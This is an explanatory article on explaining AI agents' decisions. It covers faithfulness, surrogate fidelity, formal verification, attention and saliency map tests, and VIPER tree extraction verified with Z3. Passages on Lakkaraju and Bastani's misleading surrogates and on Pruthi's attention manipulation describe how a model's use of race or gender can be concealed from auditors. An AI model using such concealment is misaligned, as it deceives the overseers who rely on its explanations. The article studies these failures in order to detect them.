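# Explaining the decisions of AI agents with logic, rules and formal analysis

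## What it means to explain an agent's decision

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Examples include game-playing programs, robot controllers, driving systems and language models that operate software for a user. Many of these agents choose their actions using neural networks, whose decisions depend on a very large number of numerical weights that are individually meaningless to a reader. Explaining such an agent's decision means stating what produced it in a form that a person can use and preferably check. Some methods produce pictures of what the network responds to. Others state the agent's reasons as rules, trees or logical formulas, which a person can read and a computer can often test or prove.

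Research on explaining agents that learn by trial and error is called explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus even on how to classify them. Of the 238 that clearly belong to the field, only 55 tested their method in a user study. Part of the problem is that "faithful" and "interpretable" mean different things in different papers.

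### A vehicle that brakes

An AI agent driving a vehicle, for example, must choose several times a second whether to brake, keep its speed or accelerate. These three options are its actions. The information it receives at each moment is the state, and each component of the state is a feature. Here the features are the vehicle's speed, the distance to the nearest object ahead, whether the road is wet, and whether the brake lights of the car in front are on. The agent's policy is the function that maps states to actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities.

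The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward function that scores each action taken in a state. For example, braking on a wet road might slow the vehicle with probability 0.9 and cause a skid with probability 0.1. The reward might be slightly positive for progress and heavily negative for a collision. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its policy to maximize the reward it can expect over time. It can do this from experience alone, without an environment model, which is a mathematical description of how actions change the state. This training favors policies that earn more reward, regardless of which features they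 rely on, so it does not determine the agent's reasons for acting.

### Four questions

Suppose the vehicle brakes hard on a street that looks empty. People may want to know quite different things about it:

1. Why did it brake?
2. Why did it brake and not keep its speed?
3. What does it do in general?
4. Can it ever accelerate towards something close in front of it?

An answer to "why did it brake?" identifies what in the current state led to that action. It often also answers "why didn't it keep its speed?", because every why-question has a "rather than" built into it, as *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes, quoting the psychologist Hilton. The explanation depends on the alternative, so a single action can have several correct explanations, one for each thing the agent might have done instead. For example, a vehicle may have braked rather than kept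 its speed because of an object 18 metres ahead, and braked rather than accelerated because it was already at the speed limit.

The question about general behaviour concerns the whole policy. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) adds a level between the single action and the whole policy, called a behaviour, which is a pattern of actions across many episodes. Any function that assigns a number to a policy can define a behaviour, for instance how often the vehicle brakes on a clear road, and the question is then why that number is high. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) gives a more detailed list of questions, including "what if?", "how to be?" (which inputs would have to change to get a certain outcome) and "how to still be?" (which inputs could change without altering it).

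Whether the vehicle can ever accelerate towards a nearby object is a different kind of question, one that requires proof. No number of explained examples can settle it, because the dangerous state may be one that nobody has looked at.

Researchers have given these questions unequal attention. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions, although accidents usually involve several actions in sequence.

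### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be good in two largely unrelated ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call it faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the model's decision, and plausible if people find it convincing.

Their example of plausibility without a guarantee of faithfulness is an extra component trained on explanations written by people to produce its own in prose. Attached to the vehicle, it might produce "I braked because a pedestrian was approaching the kerb." A careful driver would say the same, but the component might produce this sentence even if the policy had reacted to a shadow. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose the training data contained rain mostly on days of heavy traffic, and the policy learned to brake whenever the road is wet. "It braked because the road was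 wet; the distance ahead played no part" would then be a faithful explanation. A passenger would find it absurd, but an engineer would find it extremely useful.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. The judge's decision then rests partly on that belief. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since an odd one would at least have prompted the judge to look again. Winikoff and colleagues similarly think that, for agents, an invented explanation may be worse than none. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria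 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the law as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, warn that the demand for friendly, convincing explanations from language models may be making those explanations less faithful.

Asking people whether an explanation is good measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people work better with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it by trusting the answers with meaningful words highlighted,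 even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

The last step is to test the explanation against the agent itself. An intervention test changes a single factor and checks whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts. For example, a tester might dry the road, leave everything else alone, and see whether the vehicle still brakes. The result depends on the exact test. Suppose the vehicle brakes whenever its radar or its camera reports an obstacle, both do, and the explanation names only the radar. If the tester blanks out everything except the radar reading, the vehicle still brakes. If the tester blanks out only the radar, the vehicle still brakes because of the camera. The explanation therefore does perfectly on a test of sufficiency but fails a test of comprehensiveness, which checks whether removing the named features weakens the decision. Shanklin and colleagues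 prove that these two criteria, and a third that compares predicted with observed changes in the model's output, can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They do not conclude that faithfulness should be abandoned. Its general definition leaves choices open, and these have to be justified by how the explanation will be used. For example, someone who wants to know whether replacing a faulty radar would have prevented the braking needs the comprehensiveness test.

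Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness makes sense. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, so it will differ from the model on some inputs. They call for assessing faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks or regions of inputs.

### Surrogates and fidelity

One common way to explain an opaque agent is to fit a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate it, and then derive the explanation from that model. The simpler model is called a surrogate, and it is scored by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it chooses the same action as the original. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) writes fidelity as 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) is the expected rate at which the explanation E and the black box B disagree on the data.

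A surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful to the policy, because an average over ordinary driving gives almost no weight to emergencies. Suppose 100 states are recorded from a drive. In 95 of them the road is clear and the vehicle keeps its speed, and in the other 5 a pedestrian stands at the kerb and it brakes. The surrogate "always keep the speed" agrees with the policy in 95 states, so its fidelity is 95%. But an investigator who wants to know why the vehicle braked is asking about the other 5, and the surrogate is wrong in all of them.

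Even in the 95 cases where the surrogate agrees with the policy, it may give the wrong reason. For example, the policy might keep its speed because the distance ahead is large, while the surrogate keeps it because the brake lights of the car in front are off. These two features go together in normal traffic, so the surrogate can choose the same action for a different reason. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice, in which a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. Since both features correlate with race in the data, a surrogate whose explanation is "arrest predicted because the person is black" can match the model's predictions well and still misdescribe how the model computes them.

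Lakkaraju and Bastani used the same mechanism in reverse, so that the surrogate conceals the use of race instead of inventing it. Their proof needs only two features that are always equal in the data. If the black box uses the forbidden feature and the explanation uses the permitted one, the explanation has perfect fidelity but is misleading. They then built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and several surrogates for it. Of the law students who saw the classifier's actual rules, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it. Of those who saw a surrogate with 98.2% fidelity that left out race and gender and mentioned earlier jail terms and missed court dates, 88% would have. Of those who saw a surrogate with 98.9% fidelity that did mention race and gender, 10% would have. The percentages are rough because the study had only 41 participants in four groups, but the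 gap is far too wide to be explained by the small sample, and differences in fidelity clearly did not cause it.

Both kinds of failure depend on features that are correlated in the data. An intervention changes one of these features without changing the others. For example, if an intervention switches on the brake lights of a car 80 metres ahead, the surrogate brakes but the policy keeps driving.

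A stricter standard would require a surrogate to match the original on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that this is possible for some models, as Vidal and Schiffer compiled whole collections of decision trees into single equivalent trees. They also showed that deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to such a collection is NP-hard, so no known method avoids an explosion in computation time in the worst cases. An exact surrogate could be used to answer any question about the original's behaviour, but most surrogates are supported only by a fidelity score, which measures how well they match the original on sampled states. This score is also an unreliable guide to how well the surrogate performs. In experiments with video games, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with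 RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) found that one surrogate with 82.9% fidelity played badly, while another with 54.7% played slightly better than the agent it was imitating.

Rudin recommends using an interpretable policy, such as a short list of rules, instead of explaining an opaque one with a surrogate. The explanation is then built in, because it can be read from the structure that computes the decision. She also holds that the supposed loss of accuracy is often a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. Her argument against surrogates is good, but Jacovi and Goldberg insist on testing whether a particular system's explanation is really built in. Many researchers took attention maps for built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. A rule list over readable features passes this test easily, but if the features come from another opaque network, the list explains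 only the last step of the decision.

### Predicting what the agent will do

Simulatability is whether a person can use an explanation to predict what the agent will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure it. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one decision with its explanation and predicts what happens when the input changes. Counterfactual simulation is much closer to an intervention test.

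*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions that some researchers treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, though the paper itself uses simulatability to capture usefulness. It seems better to keep simulatability and faithfulness separate, since an explanation can have one without the other. A passenger who has learned "it brakes when the brake lights ahead come on" will predict the vehicle correctly on most days but be wrong about the reason. A complete printout of the network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict what the vehicle will do.

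Because studies with people are expensive, researchers have begun to use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in a study of text classifiers. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 when predicting the classifier's outputs, even though they were given only the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. They appear to have solved the task themselves, and adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

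### Specifications and proofs

Formal verification, which engineers developed to check computer hardware and software, provides tools for determining what an agent can ever do. It starts from a specification, a precise statement in logic of what the system must or must not do, such as "whenever the distance ahead is below 10 metres, the agent does not accelerate." Verifying the specification means proving that it holds in every case covered or finding a case in which it fails.

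Checking a specification often involves a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical or arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. The constraints describe a violation, in this case that the distance is below 10 metres and the policy's output is "accelerate". If the solver finds feature values that satisfy both, those values are a counterexample, a concrete state in which the vehicle misbehaves. If it establishes that no such values exist, the specification holds for every state, including those that no test drive reached.

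*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that a policy can be robust at each step and still become unsafe over a long run, as small errors accumulate. Specifications about whole runs need temporal logic, which adds words for time. "Within n steps" sets a deadline. "Eventually" means at some future moment, as in "the vehicle eventually reaches its destination." "Always" means at every moment from now on, so "the vehicle never collides" is an "always" statement. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example that the agent must stay out of unsafe positions for 30 steps.

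Model checking tests such statements by systematically exploring the states a system can reach. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of policies for maintaining a network of bridges, follows the standard workflow of modeling the system, writing the requirement in temporal logic, and giving both to a program called a model checker. For an agent, the model is a Markov decision process combined with the agent's policy. Because the policy fixes what happens at every choice, only chance remains, and the result is a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities of moving from one to the next. The checker then computes the probability that the property holds. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a policy that satisfies "eventually reach the goal, with probability at least 0.8" but violates the same statement when the threshold is 0.9.

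Such a result is certain within the environment model but may not hold on a real road, as a small calculation for the vehicle shows. An obstacle stands two steps ahead and the policy brakes at each step. In the model, the brakes grip with probability 0.9 at each step, independently, and a collision happens only if they fail at both steps. The probability of a collision within two steps is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the specification "below 0.02" holds, and further testing inside that model could not overturn it. If the real road is icy and the brakes grip with probability only 0.6, the probability of a collision is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The policy is the same and the proof is still correct, but the proof assumed brakes that grip with probability 0.9. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) states that a model checker establishes whether a property holds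 or fails "within the model". The result also depends on the features, which a broken sensor may report wrongly, and on the specification, which may forbid collisions with cars but omit cyclists.

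## Attention and saliency maps put to the test

Many explanations of a neural network's decision are colored maps laid over an image or a text, with bright colors on the parts that supposedly mattered. Two common kinds are attention maps and saliency maps. Researchers have run intervention tests on both, and the results are reason to be cautious about either.

### How the maps are made

Attention is a component of many neural networks that computes a weighted average. The network gives each input a score. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 become roughly 8, 1 and 1, and dividing by 10 gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The network multiplies each input's value by its weight, adds the results and passes the sum to later layers. An attention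 map shows the weights as colors over the words or image regions they belong to.

A saliency map records how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. One method computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a pixel changes. Others blur a small region, or paint over an object with the background color, and measure how much the network's outputs for each action change. Attention and saliency maps overlap in practice. Saulières counts 32 works that explain agents with saliency maps, and 15 of them take their maps from attention.

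An attention map shows each input's share of an average but not the input's value, so the map alone doesn't show whether different weights would change the decision. Suppose the vehicle's network averages three inputs, for the distance ahead, the wet road and the brake lights in front, and each has the value 2. With weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) the average is 1.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2. With weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) it is 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.6 = 2. The first map highlights the distance and the second highlights the brake lights, yet the later layers receive the same number and the vehicle does the same thing. If the values were 5, 2 and −1, the same two sets of weights would give 4.1 and −0.1, and the decision might well change.

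### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied how often real networks behave like the first of these cases. They trained networks to classify texts (film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects, hospital discharge summaries), to answer questions about a passage, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main network was recurrent, which means it read a text word by word and stored a numerical state at each word. It read in both directions, and attention then averaged the states.

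They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews, but only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes of a task that separates baseball posts from hockey posts. It was about 0.65 on both tasks in a simpler network without the recurrent part.

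They then changed the weights and held everything else fixed. In one experiment they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In another they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap.

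One film review in their data ends by calling the film a waste of time. The network gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, both with its original attention weights, which fell mainly on "waste" and look like an excellent explanation, and with other weights found by the search, which fell mainly on "was". Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Across all the tasks, many texts had alternative weights whose divergence from the originals was near the maximum. The clearest exception was recognizing diabetes from discharge summaries, where a few words almost settle a positive case and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

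Jain and Wallace concluded that an attention map should not be presented as the reason for a prediction, because the model would have made the same prediction with a very different map. They also acknowledged weaknesses in their case: gradients are not a ground truth, the attention component might never have produced the weights their search found, and a prediction may have several good explanations.

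### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the comparison with gradients and deletions convincing but objected on three grounds to the experiments with altered weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first objected that attention weights are not free parameters, because a trained component computes them and the rest of the network learned together with that component. Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights separately for each text, but had not produced a network that would compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions while moving their attention as far from the original's as possible. On film reviews, one such network's predictions differed from the original's by an average of only 0.014, with an attention divergence of 0.405. They regard this as evidence that the earlier method had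 exaggerated how much attention can change without affecting predictions. Their full results give attention less support, though, because another network reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, while its predictions differed by 0.022 on average, with no real loss of accuracy.

The second objection, which Wiegreffe and Pinter hold, was that attention can offer *an* explanation without offering the only one. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and the network reduces them to a single number, so many weightings will produce the same number. This argument is a good defense of maps as plausible accounts. It works less well for faithfulness, because "it was negative because of the attention on *waste*" suggests that the prediction depended on that attention, and in this review it did not.

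Their third objection was that Jain and Wallace had no baseline for how much attention normally varies. They retrained the network from eight random starting points. The weights varied a good deal between runs for patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights there less impressive, but were surprisingly stable for short film-review sentences. They also fixed all the attention weights to be equal. On news articles, the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped the two news tasks from their later tests because attention cannot explain a decision that doesn't need it. That is a fair experimental choice, but anyone who had drawn attention maps for those tasks would have been explaining decisions with a component that did almost nothing.

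Their best evidence in favor of attention comes from a transfer test. They took the attention weights from the recurrent network and used them in a simpler one that processes each word without seeing its neighbors. On the diabetes task, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the imported ones. With weights from a network trained to have different attention, it scored 0.503. The recurrent network's learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But a word can be informative about diabetes without having determined the network's prediction for a particular patient, and the transfer test can't show whether it did.

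Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, offered a reason why the maps misled. In a recurrent network, the state stored at "waste" also contains information from the rest of the review, and the state stored at "was" may contain information from "waste", so the weight on a state is not a weight on that word alone. They trained the network to keep each state close to its own word, and they report that this makes attention a more credible guide. However, their measure of success relies on human judgment of which words are relevant, so it partly measures plausibility. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues, who trained networks to keep their attention off chosen words without losing accuracy. A developer could use that method to hide a bias, much as the misleading surrogates for bail decisions did.

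### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Viewers use saliency maps of agents to explain behavior that extends over many frames, so these maps have to support a larger claim. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used saliency maps of agents that play Atari video games. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers in a pool of 90. Every claim treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behavior. Only three came with any further experiment. Some would be hard to test. For example, one claim was that the agent in a submarine game noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show that the agent had not "misunderstood".

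To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues wrote them in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognize a certain thing, which results in a certain behavior. They then changed the state of the game and rendered the new images with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Blurring pixels, by contrast, produces images that the game could never show, and the network's response to them may mean little.

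Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses. The best known concerned Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the maps light up around it, so researchers had inferred that the agent aims at tunnels. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright area with it, but it did not do so reliably. The tunnel grew dimmer on the map when the bricks shifted left and brighter when they shifted right, and mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended heavily on location. The study did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at some tunnels, but the map is poor evidence that it does.

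The other two hypotheses concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Every change affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the score did influence play. But the score's brightness followed nearly the same course whether the agent played well or badly, so the map alone would not have shown that play had got worse. With the method that masks whole objects, correlations between the change in brightness and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274.

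The last hypothesis was that enemies grow brighter on the saliency map as they approach, because the agent has learned to watch nearby enemies. The researchers thought they saw this in the recordings, but 1,000 recorded frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness across the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations lay between −0.063 and 0.039.

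The study covers two games and one type of agent, so it can't give a general failure rate for saliency maps, but it does show that a careful viewer can easily form a wrong explanation from one. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, trace the problem to a missing ground truth, since nobody knows independently how a trained network decides. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow, and its memory and screen match the reference version exactly on all 64 games they checked. Every part of the console's mechanism is known, so researchers could check a saliency map of it against the facts. Maier and colleagues have shown that this is feasible, but they haven't yet tested any explanation method for agents.

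### Tests on current transformers and robots

These disputes concerned older networks. Current language models and many robot controllers are transformers, which apply attention in every layer, and researchers still treat their attention maps as explanations. *WorldGuide* (2026) presents a robot controller and reports that the controller's attention falls on task-critical regions, with very little on background clutter. The paper cites this as evidence of "strong immunity to visual distractor noise" and describes it as "providing high interpretability".

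In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) that received the most attention, altered the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained. They then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size. In one of their examples, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, while an empty text scores 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. If the two words preserve more of the signal than 46 of the 50 random sets, attention has a win rate of 92%.

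The results depended heavily on how they altered the remaining text. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, deleting the other tokens gave attention in the model Llama-3.2 a win rate of 86.4%, while replacing them with tokens from other texts gave 42.6%, which is worse than chance. For Qwen, both methods gave about 77% on the same task, which is much better evidence that attention picks out tokens the model uses. Switching methods changed the verdict in 5 of 28 comparisons. Win rates also had no detectable correlation with the words that people had marked as important, so a map that looks sensible is no more likely to pass.

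A more direct intervention changes the attention itself. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, first showed that in some small language models, prepositions and commas affect how well the model predicts later words. They then added a constant to the attention scores of such tokens, which raised the attention they received by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in two models and seemed to get worse in a third, while in a fourth, gains and losses roughly cancelled. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what the network computes at their positions, regardless of how much attention they receive. The evidence is thin in places, because they ran two of the models from only two random starting points, and they confirmed the rise in attention at short distances but measured its effects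 at longer ones.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative recent test on agents. They studied robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They blocked attention along chosen paths, rather than reading the attention weights, and counted how often the robot still completed its task in simulation. The table gives success rates for one controller, π0.5, on two sets of tasks, each rate based on 200 attempts.

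| Attention blocked | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| From movements to instruction | 39.0% | 96.5% |
| From movements to images | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Between instruction and images, while reading them | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Between instruction and images, and from movements to instruction | 71.5% | 10.5% |

On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the controller did not need to attend to the instruction while producing its movements, but success collapsed when the instruction and the images could not exchange information earlier. The image positions probably already contained information from the instruction by the time the controller acted, the problem Tutek and Šnajder had described in recurrent networks. An attention map of the movement stage might therefore wrongly suggest that the controller ignores language, and a map drawn over the camera image would have attributed to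 the image information that came from the text.

Results from blocking are also hard to interpret. On LIBERO-10, blocking the early exchange reduced the success rate to zero, but also blocking a second path brought it back to 71.5%. A partly blocked network may fail because it is in an unfamiliar condition, so the drop in success doesn't simply measure how much useful information a path carries. Shi and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to what is necessary under this particular intervention. They also found that the controllers attended to the objects relevant to the task but often ignored small changes in the wording of the instruction, so attention to the right object did not mean that the robot was following the instruction.

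*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that navigate by following written directions. It masks groups of inputs and measures how far the planned path shifts in position and angle. This shows how the inputs affect the decision, which an attention weight alone doesn't show.

### What maps are still good for

Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes exploration as their main use with agents so far. It proposes making this use more systematic by measuring attention patterns numerically. A map takes little effort to produce and can point to something nobody would have thought to test, such as the displayed score in Amidar. The WorldGuide claim about distractors could become a proper finding if someone added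 clutter to the scene and counted the failures.

The few tested claims in the survey by Atrey and colleagues show how well testing can work. Annasamy and Sycara's visualizations suggested that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorized positions in the maze. When the researchers placed one extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training, the agent went past without eating it. Rupprecht and colleagues saw images suggesting that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. When they let it play several games, most of its deaths were from suffocation.

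## A decision tree extracted from a network that plays Pong

A decision tree shows the agent's reason as a series of tests, whereas a saliency map leaves the viewer to guess it. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, for example "is the distance ahead below 20 metres?", and the answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives an action. The tests and leaves are the tree's nodes. A tree gives an action for every state, so it can serve as a policy, and its simple structure makes it much easier to verify than a neural network.

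Trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning, however. Networks learn through many tiny adjustments to their weights, but a tiny change to a tree's threshold usually has no effect on its actions, while a slightly larger one changes them abruptly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoided the problem by training a network and then fitting a tree to imitate it. They wanted policies that a solver could verify more than ones a person could read.

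### How VIPER builds the tree

The obvious way to imitate a network is to record it playing and fit a tree to the record. But the tree will make some mistakes, and a mistake can take it into a state that the network never reached, where the record offers no guidance. An earlier algorithm called DAGGER deals with this by letting the tree play and labeling the states it reaches with the actions the network would have chosen there. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, also concentrates on the states where a wrong action costs most:

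1. Run the current policy several times and record the states it visits. In the first round the current policy is the network itself, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would choose.
3. Add these labeled states to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the whole collection, picking costly states more often.
5. Fit a tree to the new set with CART, a standard algorithm that looks at each node for the test that best separates the actions.
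6. Repeat from step 1 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the tree that performed best.

Step 4 needs a measure of cost. Let V(s) be the total reward the network can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the total it can expect if it takes action a first and then continues as usual. The weight of a state is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions. The weight is therefore the loss from choosing the worst action in that state.

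Suppose the vehicle can keep its speed, brake or accelerate. On a clear road these actions might have values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8, so the choice makes little difference and the weight is 10 − 9.8 = 0.2. If a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, braking might be worth 10 and the other two actions 0, so the weight is 10. VIPER will draw the pedestrian state 50 times as often as the clear one.

This helps with rare emergencies. In the drive with 95 clear states and 5 pedestrian states, "always keep the speed" had a fidelity of 95%. With the weights above, the clear states have a total weight of 95 × 0.2 = 19 and the pedestrian states 5 × 10 = 50, so about 72% of the new training set will be pedestrian states. "Always keep the speed" agrees with the policy on only about 28% of this set, so CART is likely to add a test for pedestrians, which would greatly improve the agreement.

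Bastani and colleagues also prove that counting disagreements can rank policies in the wrong order. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. In a hypothetical 30-step version, a hatch near the left end leads to a reward of 30, and the right end gives 29.5. The best policy is to walk left and climb down through the hatch. "Always go left" disagrees with it at one step in 30 but misses the hatch and earns nothing, while "always go right" disagrees at 29 steps and earns 29.5.

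### Results on Atari Pong

In Atari Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and scores range from −21 to 21. The network that served as teacher had a perfect average score of 21 over 50 games. VIPER ran for 80 rounds, with 10 recorded runs in each, and produced a tree of 769 nodes that also scored 21. Bastani and colleagues compared the smallest trees that reached a given score with VIPER and with DAGGER:

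| Score reached | Nodes, VIPER | Nodes, DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

They think VIPER's trees are smaller because the weighting makes them accurate where accuracy matters. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) cast some doubt on this in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. They compared weighted and unweighted imitation on Atari Pong and found that trees of the same size performed about equally well. Their setup differed from VIPER's in that it allowed tests that combine two features and limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. Their teacher may also have supplied poor estimates of Q. The advantage of weighting may therefore depend on a teacher with good value estimates, and it's less general than the table suggests.

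The network received the game's images, while the tree received seven numbers extracted from them, which give the position and motion of the ball and the player's paddle. The tree can choose the same actions as the network, but it can't show how the network gets from pixels to an action. For example, if the network had reacted to the displayed score, the tree's tests could not have shown this.

### Turning "never loses" into a formula

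Bastani and colleagues needed a model of the environment to prove that a policy never loses, and they had none for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simplified game in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces off the walls and a paddle at the bottom of the screen, and the game ends if the paddle misses it. Five numbers describe the state: the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position. They trained a new network on this game, and it survived for the full 250 steps in 50 test games. VIPER extracted a tree with only 31 nodes from the network, and the tree also played perfectly.

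A proof has to cover games of any length, but a solver can't follow an endless game step by step. Bastani and colleagues solved this by finding a cycle. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to fall to the bottom and come back. They only had to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen will be in the upper half again within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from there.

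They next wrote the game and the tree as arithmetic. In free flight, the ball's next position is its present position plus its velocity. At a wall, one of the velocities changes sign. The tree determines whether the paddle moves left, moves right or stays. All of this divides the possible states into regions, and within each region the next state is a simple linear function of the present one. Let φ₁ be the statement that the state at step 1 follows from the state at step 0 by these rules, φ₂ the same for step 2, and so on. Let ψ₀ mean "the ball is in the upper half at step 0", and likewise for later steps. The claim to prove is then

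(φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀ ∧ ψ₀) ⇒ (ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ ∨ … ∨ ψ₄₀),

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ⇒ means "implies". In words, if the game follows its rules for 40 steps and the ball starts in the upper half, then the ball is in the upper half at one of those steps.

Bastani and colleagues gave the solver Z3 the negation of this formula. A counterexample would be a game in which the ball leaves the upper half and does not return in time, which means the paddle missed it.

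Z3 found a losing case for the tree, which had appeared to play perfectly. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined the case and found a region of states in which the tree chose a clearly bad action, so they added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. They also found that they could fix the problem without changing the tree by lengthening the paddle by one unit. Z3 proved that no losing case remained after either repair, and every check took less than five seconds. Only the added test improves the agent, because the longer paddle just makes the game easier, and the proof for it does not apply to the original paddle.

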